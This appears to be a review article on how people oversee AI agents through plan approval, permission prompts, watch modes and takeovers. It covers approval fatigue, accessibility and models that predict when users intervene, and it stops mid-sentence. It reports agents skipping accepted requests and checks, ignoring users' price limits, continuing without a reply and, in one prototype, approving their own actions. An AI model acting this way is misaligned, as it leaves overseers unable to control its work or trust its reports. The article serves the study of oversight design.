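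Plover also marks a step as failed and proposes a repair itself when the agent seems stuck, meaning that the agent repeats the same actions while the screen barely changes. To check for screen changes, Plover compares short digital fingerprints of successive screenshots and counts them as similar unless they differ by more than 40 bits. If these fingerprints have 64 bits, like those in the paper's evaluation, two unrelated pictures would typically differ by only about 32. Plover would then usually treat an agent as stuck even if its repetitive clicks were making progress, and the status bar could wrongly show a failure.

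The analyst can take over the remote computer and operate it directly, but Plover doesn't yet update the plan with what she did. After she hands control back, the plan may still show a step as pending even though she has already done it.

The team tested repair using 38 desktop and browser tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Plover, running on the same model, completed 12 without help. The paper's first author then reran the other 26, stepping in about twice per task with corrections that took less than 30 seconds each. Seventeen of these succeeded fully, six succeeded partly and three failed.

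Venkatesan and colleagues describe this gain as an upper bound, since an expert made the corrections. The gain is uncertain even for an expert, because nobody gave the agent a second unaided attempt at the 26 tasks. The agent had just completed twelve tasks on the list of known failures without help, so it might have completed a few more on another try. The paper reports no user test of the redesigned interface, so we don't know whether the labels "draft", "proposal" and "locked" resolve the confusion that prompted them.

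### Waypoint: what the plan rests on

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a plan format for coding agents that shows which steps depend on a guess. A list of steps alone doesn't show this. One of the paper's test tasks required deleted bookmarks in Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager, to move to a Trash folder from which the user can restore them.

The developer gives this task to Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. At this stage the agent may read the project's code but write only to the plan. The plan opens with the expected result, what the work excludes, and which sources the agent inspected or couldn't reach. It then lists its assumptions and labels each as supported by evidence in the code, a named outside source, a check planned for later, or only the agent's assertion. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the plan must link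 to a check or state what follows if the assumption is false.

The plan also lists the main design decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with acceptance criteria. The agent can test some of these by running a command, but a person has to judge others, such as whether a page looks right. Details that only the agent needs are collapsed.

In Waypoint, a reviewer can comment on a passage of the plan, edit the text, add a criterion or reject an assumption. "Send back" returns the plan and all the feedback to the agent, which writes a new version. "Accept plan" seals the plan and starts the work. One developer in the study wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the Trash for 30 days and the page to show how many days were left, which is the kind of request a reviewer can make in a comment. The finished Trash page showed the days remaining.

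Waypoint doesn't make reviewers confirm each assumption, and any they leave alone counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this because reviewers could start clicking through compulsory confirmations without checking them. As a result, reviewers must approve the plan as a whole (a gate) but can choose whether to change each assumption (a switch), and the record looks the same whether someone checked an assumption or nobody read it.

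Sixteen developers who had never seen Karakeep's code planned one feature with Waypoint and another with their agent's built-in plan mode. They stopped once they accepted a plan. The agents then implemented all 32 plans unattended, and the developers never saw the results.

| Measure | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
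| Separate requests, questions and endorsements | 83 | 54 |
| Of these, asking for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Of these, correcting what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Sense of control (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Average cost of implementation | $4.15 | $3.29 |

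The review times include waiting for the agent to revise the plan. Developers made more requests with Waypoint than with the built-in mode, and a larger share of those requests were about the software itself. With the built-in mode, a larger share were about tidying the plan or managing the session. In seven of the 32 sessions, developers made no requests and asked no questions.

Fifteen of the sixteen participants said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the result resembles that of the Magentic-UI experiments, where confidence rose but accuracy barely improved.

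The labels on assumptions are Waypoint's most original feature, but the study provides the least evidence about them. Developers felt better able to judge a plan's assumptions with Waypoint (3.81 against 3.13 out of 5). But the paper sorts their 67 actions into comments, changes to acceptance criteria, two direct edits and one general request. Nobody seems to have used the control for rejecting an assumption, though some may have disputed one in a comment. The researchers didn't plant any false assumptions, so they can't tell whether the labels help people find them.

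Reviewing the plan made no difference to whether the implementations met the basic requirements. All 32 passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 further runs in which the agent had no plan. Review added the developers' own extra requests, such as the 30-day limit. The tests were also fairly easy to pass. One run from the built-in mode passed even though the agent had skipped the planned web and mobile work.

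### Whether approving a plan is oversight

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest relevant study, has mixed findings. In it, 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The assistant first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The study examined how involving users at each stage affected the task results and users' trust.

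Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and errors in execution, and it could improve the outcome. But it did not lead them to trust the assistant more when the outcome was right and less when it was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the assistant when it had made a mistake because its plans seemed plausible. Taking part was also mentally demanding, lowered people's confidence in their own decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

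Editing a plan can therefore improve the work without making the user a good judge of it. The improvement may be enough for a low-stakes task, but someone responsible for catching errors also needs to judge the work well, and involvement didn't give users that ability in this study.

In an evaluation, Plover planned and carried out 25 tasks reconstructed from recorded sessions, without human help. On average, 97 percent of a plan's steps were specific enough to execute, but the plans covered only 62 percent of the kinds of activity in the recordings. A reader could find every step sensible and not notice what was missing, which may be why plans are persuasive. Some of the clicking in the recordings was random, so some of the missing activity may have been unnecessary.

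Five of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed went further, treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judging the output by how good the plan looked. They checked the plan instead of reviewing much of the code, which would have been far more work. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. Others were stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. These are people's own descriptions of their habits, and nobody measured how much code they read.

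Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten practitioners before designing Waypoint, and some had the opposite habit. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or treated the review as a routine. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could undo it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Another barely looked at the finished code, having already read the plan.

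Either habit can work for one person who does the other check properly. It is riskier on a team, because the person who approves the plan may be counting on the code reviewer, while the code reviewer assumes that someone has already thought the plan through.

To rely on a plan, users also need the agent to follow it. In the built-in plan mode, agents failed to follow seven of the 18 developer requests that made it into accepted plans. Six of the seven concerned tests, final checks or working in small stages. One developer had the plan end with a check of the finished work against every requirement, but the agent never did it.

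Agents did much better with Waypoint, but its separate instructions for the implementation stage also tell them to test each criterion and attach evidence. Those instructions may explain the improvement more than the review does.

On this evidence, approving a plan authorises the work, but someone still has to find out what the agent did. Felder and colleagues largely agree, writing that acceptance gives permission for a bounded proposal and "does not certify the plan or predict the code". They aim for what they call justified delegation, in which a developer approves a particular proposal because of its stated terms and evidence rather than general trust in the agent. They want interfaces to request approval again when those terms change, and to keep the agent's account of its own work separate from any independent check.

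Waypoint only partly achieves this. In the study, the agents marked 161 criteria as complete and attached evidence for each, but no person looked at that evidence during the run. The other 49 criteria needed human judgment, and nobody evaluated them. The agent also labels its own assumptions. Waypoint has it reread the draft for unstated premises, but it can't label one it never noticed. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. A label would have helped only if the agent had realised it was assuming there was no such restriction.

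Feng and colleagues give a different reason for planning ahead. If users can see the whole plan before the agent starts, they can assign themselves the risky steps, such as those involving passwords, even when the agent could do them. Feng and colleagues prefer this to asking for approval at every new step, which can become repetitive and lead users to approve steps without checking them. Users keep control of the steps they assign themselves, even if they read the rest of the plan carelessly. However, this works only if the risks are apparent from the plan, and the Cocoa studies didn't test it because they involved research tasks with little at stake.

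Venkatesan and colleagues concede that visible plans may encourage people to accept progress too readily. They suggest that future interfaces should mark fragile steps and low-confidence decisions, and prompt users to check the places where errors are likely.

### Reading a plan without seeing it

Someone using a screen reader can't take in a plan's length, progress and problems at a glance as a sighted user can, so the text of each step has to include this information. Nora's second step could read "Step 2 of 5, yours, waiting for you: choose the starting papers."

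Before a listener hears the steps of a plan, she should also hear that it is only a proposal, along with a summary of what has changed. A warning that an assumption has no evidence should come before the assumption. If the software replaces steps 4 and 5 while she is listening to step 3, it has to tell her without making her lose her place. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the World Wide Web Consortium's testable criteria for accessible web content, cover several of these points.

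The main text of the three papers doesn't discuss how a screen reader would present the plan, though Feng and colleagues name accessibility among the benefits that other researchers have found in closer collaboration with agents. In Cocoa, a user can add and delete steps from the keyboard, but the paper doesn't say whether the toggle that assigns a step works without a mouse, or whether the spinner, tick and question mark have text equivalents. The orange highlight on a waiting step doesn't help users who can't see it.

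Plover relies the most on sight. It shows progress as a row of icons and the revision history as a branching diagram, and its most distinctive correction tool is drawing on a screenshot. Users can also type instructions, but all six people who tried the prototype found drawing more precise than words alone for pointing out a place on the screen, so a blind user would be left with the less precise method.

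Waypoint's plan may be the easiest to make accessible, because it is a text file in the developer's own project. A blind developer could read the assumptions and their evidence in a familiar editor. Comments and acceptance happen in a separate viewer, which would need its own testing with screen readers. Folding away the agent's details should help, since the developer would have less to listen to before reaching a decision.

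Hearing a plan's status matters for safety as well as convenience. An early Plover tester misread a replacement plan as a set of additions even while looking at it. A listener who gets no spoken cue could approve a replacement, thinking it was the plan already in force.

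## Permission prompts in Claude Code and OpenAI's agents

Permission prompts can interrupt users throughout a task, whereas users approve a plan only once, before the work starts. Claude Code, which works on a developer's files, and OpenAI's browsing agents, which fill in forms and buy things, both started out with these prompts. In 2026 Anthropic stopped showing most of them by default in Claude Code, while OpenAI's agents still ask before each purchase.

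### What Claude Code asks

A permission mode sets which actions Claude Code may take without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six.

| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands inside the project folder without asking |
| Plan | Reads and explores, but normally edits nothing until the user approves a plan |
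| Auto | Lets an automated check decide on most actions in the user's place |
| Don't ask | Refuses any action that would have needed a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Takes nearly every action without a prompt or a check |

The user presses Shift+Tab to switch between the common modes, and a status bar shows the current one, for example "accept edits on". The names don't fully explain what the modes do. "Don't ask" and "bypass permissions" both end the prompts, but "don't ask" refuses the actions that would have prompted the user, while "bypass permissions" allows them. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete files in the project folder. In the settings file, "default" still selects Manual mode, which is no longer the default.

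Some prompts offer more than yes or no. When Claude Code asks about a command in Manual mode, one option can be "Yes, and switch to auto mode". By choosing it, a user who meant to decide about one command also turns off most later prompts in the session. In Herrmann's terms, the prompt allows a reconfiguration as well as an intervention.

Another prompt better separates the user's decision from how long it lasts. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder in auto mode, the user can allow or refuse it. Either way, she chooses whether her answer is permanent or Claude Code should prompt her again next time.

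In plan mode, the user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit, or keep planning. She can also edit the plan in her own text editor. She is therefore deciding both what work will be done and how closely she will oversee it. Basing both decisions on a plan is risky, because plausible plans led people to trust a mistaken assistant in the study by He and colleagues.

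### Automatic approval as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code asked by default before every file write and terminal command when Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026. On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In current versions, it is the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

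Users in auto mode can still write "ask" rules that force a prompt before particular commands, such as sending code to a shared repository, and "deny" rules that block an action in every mode. Ordinary prompts also return after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But a user who wants to be asked for approval at a particular point now usually has to arrange it during set-up.

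The new default may also remove the agent's own pauses to ask for clarification. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that on complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without such questions unless the user's instructions call for them.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

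Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The second point weakens the first. Suppose two users each get 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. One reads every prompt and refuses the ten dangerous commands, plus 20 that she would rather do differently. The other carelessly refuses 30 harmless commands because they look unfamiliar, and approves all ten dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97 percent. To tell them apart, we'd need to know how often each approves a request that she should have refused.

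Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of plans, so they evidently do push back when they have something to think about. The comparison is suggestive, but people also have more reason to reject a plan than a permission prompt. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes, and a plan contains choices on which reasonable people differ. A developer may care a great deal about a feature's design but have no opinion on the command that lists the files. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

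Users' settings are better evidence that they found the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allowed any command outright and another 43 percent whose rules had nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without automatic approval, those sessions would realistically have had no check at all, which is probably the best argument for changing the default.

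People who approve routine commands in advance no longer see prompts for them, so the remaining prompts should be somewhat less routine. That makes the 97 percent approval rate a little more worrying, though it doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

### An illustration: 200 prompts a day

Anthropic says the prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a developer who gets 200 and spends ten seconds on each:

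200 × 10 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

If a user gets 200 permission prompts in a working day and reads each for 10 seconds, she spends about 33 minutes reading them. At an approval rate of 97 percent, she refuses six, or one for about every five and a half minutes of reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, she sees one every five working days, after nearly three hours of reading. If she spends two seconds on each prompt instead, she saves almost 27 minutes a day, and on most days nothing bad happens.

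A conscientious person can develop approval fatigue this way. Each careless click saves time and nearly always turns out fine, so she learns to keep clicking. The calculation doesn't include the 200 interruptions to her other work, which may bother her more than the half hour.

### From approving to monitoring

Experienced users turn off permission prompts more often than new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work that follows each user message), compared with 5 percent for new users.

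Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which we would not expect if they had simply stopped paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's explanation that new users approve each step and so rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Baum and Laux call the first kind of control a gate and the second a switch.

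The figures make this reading plausible, but they also allow others. Longer turns give people more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's later analysis, a message from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. If those numbers applied here, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users slightly less often. The comparison is rough, because expertise in a task is different from time spent with a tool, but longer turns may explain part of the rise in interruptions per turn. Anthropic also notes that the default settings then required manual approval, so some of the shift may come from people configuring the product the way they had wanted it from the start. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a self-selected group who liked the product enough to keep using it.

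Even experienced users left more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. The data can't show whether anyone was watching during those turns.

The people in the February study who moved to monitoring had often started by approving actions one at a time, so they had seen what the agent tends to do. Since August, most new users have started by monitoring. Going by Bainbridge's argument, they will probably be worse at monitoring because they have had less practice judging individual actions.

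### What Anthropic compared

Anthropic asked whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a lower standard than a careful reviewer. It used security tests, an experiment and records of real use to find out.

In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 percent. In 800 cases only the check caught the command, and in six only the person did.

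Unlike the 97 percent, this figure measures how well people catch dangerous commands, because everyone should have refused these. The test also gives direct evidence of approval fatigue, since testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, the developer in the illustration would catch one dangerous command roughly every 37 working days, after some 20 hours of reading prompts.

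The testers had less to lose than a developer does, because the files weren't theirs. Someone whose own work is at risk might well catch more than one in seven, but seems less likely to catch nine in ten, particularly late in the day. So the direction of the result is probably right for typical users, but the size of the gap is specific to these testers and commands.

The records of real use are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions,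 so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions in either mode.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that rarely stops can do more paid work. In the same announcement, it promotes its models for runs lasting hours and says that at companies that have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic also designed the comparison. The independent developer Simon Willison still accepts the central point that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands got through. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

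### Confirmation, takeover and watch mode at OpenAI

OpenAI's browsing agents act on other people's websites, where users often can't undo a mistake. Their prompts therefore concentrate on logins, payments and messages. OpenAI set the pattern in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that had its own remote browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes three ways of involving the user:

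- Confirmation: the agent should ask for approval before a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- Takeover: the agent asks the user to control the browser when a site needs a password, payment details or a CAPTCHA. It takes no screenshots of what she types.
- Watch mode: on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, the agent requires the user to supervise it closely.

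Operator also declined some tasks altogether, including bank transactions.

Watch mode is unusual because it makes human-on-the-loop oversight mandatory. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* lists it as a protection against both the model's mistakes and hidden instructions on web pages. Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since retired, worked similarly. Its agent paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

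A person can be present without paying attention. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour on sustained attention suggests that watch mode suits short, risky stretches, such as two minutes on a bank's website. Over a long task, it would tire the user and leave her no time for anything else. It also works only if she can follow what the agent is doing, so a blind user would need a running description in words.

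Operator was trained to ask for confirmation before significant clicks, so if the model failed to recognise that a click was significant, it didn't ask, as in Magentic-UI. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry on the product that absorbed Operator in July 2025, adds that the agent can in some cases go ahead if the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback, so a request that appears to require an answer may only give the user a chance to step in. The agent does need the user's input to check out a shopping basket.

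### Passwords and purchases in 2026

OpenAI has moved towards having users enter passwords in a separate form instead of taking over the whole browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how the agent paused at a login and prompted the user to take control. For the newer cloud browser, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* directs people to a secure sign-in form. The technology site Notebookcheck, quoting OpenAI's help page, reports that the details go straight to the remote browser and are never shown to the model. But the agent stays logged in until the session expires, so it can use the account again in later tasks, even though the user may think she is granting access only once.

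Users can still take over from the agent, but this doesn't always work. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over while the interface was frozen. Stopping to wait is safe in that situation, but it leaves the user with no way to finish the job.

The cloud browser is more careful about access. By default, it asks before using a website, but the user can let ChatGPT approve sites itself or always allow them. Consequential actions need separate confirmation under every setting, so a user can allow a shop's website without agreeing in advance to buy whatever the agent puts in the basket.

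OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026, and they became able to make payments in November. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a purchase in which the user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the check applies to every purchase.

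The scan prevents a Dot from approving its own actions, because the Dot can't supply its user's face. Ordinary prompts can lack this protection, and the agent in the unprotected version of Magentic-UI could approve its own actions. The scan still confirms only who was present, and someone who unlocks her phone dozens of times a day may complete the scan before checking the total. According to Steele, OpenAI also expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time.

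In workplaces, the person who decides when an agent must ask for approval may not be the person who uses it. OpenAI's agents for shared workspaces require human approval by default before they change anything in a connected app, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that an agent's author can configure this. A colleague who uses the agent later could reasonably assume that it will ask, even if the author has changed the default.

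### Editing the action

Most of these prompts offer a choice between yes and no, which works badly when the agent has drafted an email that is fine except for one sentence. Four participants in the Magentic-UI trial wanted a way to tell the agent what to do instead, and AgentClick provides one for agents that run in a terminal.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a review page that opens in the user's web browser. When the agent reaches a consequential step, it sends its proposal to the page and waits. The user can rewrite one paragraph of an email, reorder or delete steps in a plan, or approve some parts of a code change and comment on others. The agent then continues with the user's version.

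In one demonstration, Claude Code planned the training of an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked which software framework to use but didn't show the steps that would follow. The AgentClick page showed the whole plan, and the user added an instruction to save the model's progress every ten rounds of training. In another demonstration, a user reviewed an email on a phone, edited a paragraph and confirmed the change. The agent then sent the email from a remote server.

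Editing takes more effort than clicking yes, but it lets a person do more than approve or start again. It may also make them read the text, since they can't correct a sentence they haven't read. Zhuang and colleagues offer three demonstrations but no user study, so it is unclear whether people catch more errors this way or still press "confirm" without checking.

AgentClick relies on written instructions for when an agent should submit its work for review, which makes it easy to add to different agents. But an agent that overlooks the instructions could act without review, unless the product's own permission prompts stop it.

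A correction meant for one case can also affect later ones. In the third demonstration, the user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in one reply, and the agent used the same style in the next email. AgentClick saves such preferences in a file that the user can inspect and edit. This is convenient if both emails go to friends, but if the second goes to a bank, the user needs to notice that her request now applies to later emails too.

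### Terminal prompts through a screen reader

A terminal program can be hard to use with a screen reader even though it displays text, and Claude Code's ordinary interface is an example. Hinderer (2026), in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*, explained in March that the program drew its own cursor, which screen readers couldn't easily track, so people editing a request couldn't tell where they were in the text. Users had reported the problem three times, on Linux and macOS, and each report had been closed and locked.

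Anthropic announced a screen reader mode for Claude Code on 20 July 2026, according to Agentpedia's *Claude Code screen reader accessibility guide* (2026). The mode replaces boxes, animations and redrawn text with plain lines in reading order. Anthropic writes in *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* that it built the mode "with and for screen reader users".

A request for approval begins with the words "Permission Required:", so a screen reader user knows she needs to decide something. A numbered list of options follows, and she types a number and presses Enter, or types y or n if it's a yes-or-no question. If the agent wants to edit a file, she can hear the added and removed lines before she answers. Everything stays in the terminal's history, where she can search for the label to hear earlier requests.

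The terminal's bell rings when a prompt needs an answer, but also when the agent finishes a reply or when a tool that ran for more than five seconds finishes, so the user can't tell from the sound alone whether a prompt is waiting. Some terminals keep the bell off by default, so the user may not notice a prompt until they check the terminal.

Anthropic also notes that the screen reader mode doesn't turn on automatically when a screen reader is running, and that Claude Code announces a new permission mode when the user switches with Shift+Tab but not when they type a command, such as the one for plan mode. Sighted users can check the status bar, but screen reader users who hear no announcement may not know which actions the agent will take without asking.

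At Claude Code's ordinary plan prompt, Shift+Tab approves the plan. In most software, that key combination moves back to the previous control, and people who work by keyboard use it constantly. Someone who presses it to go back and hear the plan again could start the work instead.

Anthropic has published no measurements of how quickly or accurately people answer prompts in this mode. Listening to a long command or a changed file surely takes longer than glancing at it. At 30 seconds each, the 200 daily prompts in the earlier illustration would take 100 minutes. Blind developers might therefore gain the most from automatic approval.

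She would then depend on monitoring, which is harder to do by ear. If she reads back through earlier output while the agent works, each new line can pull her screen reader to the bottom of the screen. Anthropic's guide explains how to stop this in NVDA, a screen reader for Windows. But she still hears one line at a time, so the agent may have run several more commands by the time she reaches the one that worries her.

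## CowPilot and the record of when users take over

When an agent rarely stops to ask, its users have to decide when to step in. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recorded when users took over from a web agent in CowPilot, a browser extension that lets the person and the agent alternate control at any step. They then trained a model to predict when users would take over, so that an agent could ask only at those moments.

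### Five seconds to object

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension whose agent, before each action, highlights the button or field it is about to use and gives its reasoning in a short text. The user has at most five seconds to reject the action or pause the agent, otherwise the action goes ahead. At every step, including those that spend money, the user is what Baum and Laux call a switch.

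After a user pauses the agent, CowPilot's extension records what she clicks and types. A language model condenses this log, for example by turning a string of keystrokes into a single "type" action, and CowPilot adds the result to the agent's history. When she presses "resume", the agent has a list of what she did, whereas in Magentic-UI she would have to describe her changes herself. CowPilot's log includes typed text, and Huq and colleagues warn that tracking users may expose sensitive information. OpenAI's Operator, by contrast, took no screenshots while a user was in control.

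In one run, the agent had to find a post in a forum called "space". It opened the list of forums and got stuck. The user opened the right forum and pressed "resume", and the agent found the post and its comments.

Three of the researchers who built CowPilot tested it on 27 web tasks. The agent, running on GPT-4o, completed 48 percent of the tasks alone and 95 percent with a person, who took about one step in seven. People working without an agent completed 89 percent. With Llama 8B, a much weaker model, the person and agent together completed 81 percent, so a bad enough agent made people slightly less successful. The 95 percent is probably close to a best case, because the testers had built the tool.

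Users also had to watch CowPilot constantly. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study in which six of eight people were unsure when to check an agent, even though they could take control at any time.

The five-second countdown, like any countdown, may be too short for someone who uses a screen reader or whose limited hand movement makes the pause button slow to reach. If they don't pause in time, their log entries look the same as those of users who agreed.

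### Twenty people and 400 runs

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CowCorpus, a collection of 400 runs created with CowPilot. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choice. They were aged 20 to 30 and already familiar with agents. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the collection may leave out some runs that went badly.

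People stepped in to correct errors, as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or kept repeating an action that didn't work. They also stepped in when the agent's choices didn't match their preferences. Sometimes the agent ignored a stated limit, such as shoes "under $100", and sometimes the user hadn't stated the preference. A person buying toothpaste might not think to name her preferred brand until she sees the agent choose a different one.

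The third reason was to help the agent with pages it couldn't handle, such as those with CAPTCHAs or awkward drop-down menus. Under this reason, Huq and colleagues also include people who took over to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. That seems to be a different motive, since it depends on how serious the mistake would be and not on how hard the page is to use.

Software developers give similar reasons. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54 percent because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked.

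The agent in CowCorpus ran on GPT-4o, and a current model would make fewer errors. Preferences will probably remain a problem for longer, because even a more capable agent won't have information that the user hasn't given it, such as a preferred brand. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the average task had 0.89 requirements that the agent could learn only by asking, but agents asked 0.08 to 0.35 questions per task.

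### Four measures and four styles

Huq and colleagues describe each user with four numbers. Suppose a run has ten steps and the person acts at steps 4, 5 and 9. This counts as two interventions, because steps 4 and 5 are consecutive.

| Measure | Definition | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions ÷ all steps | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | Human steps ÷ agent steps | 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43 |
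| Mean position | Average of step number ÷ length of run, over the human steps | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.6 |
| Handback rate | Interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

For a real user, the researchers pool all her runs. They then sorted the 20 people into groups with similar numbers.

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
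| Takeover | Seldom | Late | She usually keeps control and finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Often, for many steps | Fairly late | She sometimes hands back control |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent finishes alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | She consistently hands back control |

The measures record who acted but not why, so they can mislead. If the person in the example had acted at step 10 instead of step 9, perhaps to press "pay" herself, her handback rate would drop from 1 to 0.5. A careful user who always makes the payment herself could therefore appear unwilling to return control. A user who checks every suggestion without stepping in gets the same numbers as one who isn't watching.

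Corrections after the agent finishes don't count either, though they may be more common. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code users interrupted at most 5.2 percent of turns but pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts.

The four styles are tentative. The sorting method, k-means, produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and here it divided 20 people into four. Mean position and handback rate are undefined for someone who never intervenes, because calculating either would mean dividing by zero. The researchers must have filled in some value for such users, and that choice affects who is placed in the hands-off group.

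The paper's figures for how many steps people took also conflict. In the text, people took 1,476 steps and the agent took 2,748, so people took 35 percent of the total. In a table, people averaged 1.6 steps per set task and 0.9 per free-choice task, which comes to only 500 steps over 200 runs of each. The table's figures for the agent come to 2,640 steps, close to the count in the text, so people's share by the table is 16 percent.

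### Predicting the next intervention

Huq and colleagues trained two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251. They left out the hands-off users, who had never intervened. At each step, the model received the history of the run, a screenshot, the page's accessibility tree (a structured description that screen readers also use) and the agent's proposed action, and had to output either "ask the user" or "continue". An answer was correct if it matched the person's behaviour at that step.

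The paper reports a 61.4 to 63.4 percent improvement over the untrained models, though these figures are percentage points. Gemma's share of correct answers rose from 23.9 to 85.3 percent and LLaVA's from 18.3 to 81.7 percent. But people intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that never predicts an intervention would also be right 85.3 percent of the time. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

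| Predictor | Interventions caught, of 37 | Needless questions | Correct answers, of 251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 214 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 37 |
| Gemma, untrained | 34 | 187 | 60 |
| Gemma, trained | 8 | 8 | 214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 161 |

Before training, Gemma would have asked the user a question at nearly every step. Training improved it mostly by making it ask less often, but it then missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini caught more than twice as many interventions as trained Gemma but would have interrupted users far more often. Gemini's mistakes may be preferable when an agent can spend money, since an unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer.

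Because accuracy rewards silence, the researchers added a score for timing. For each real intervention, the printed formula is:

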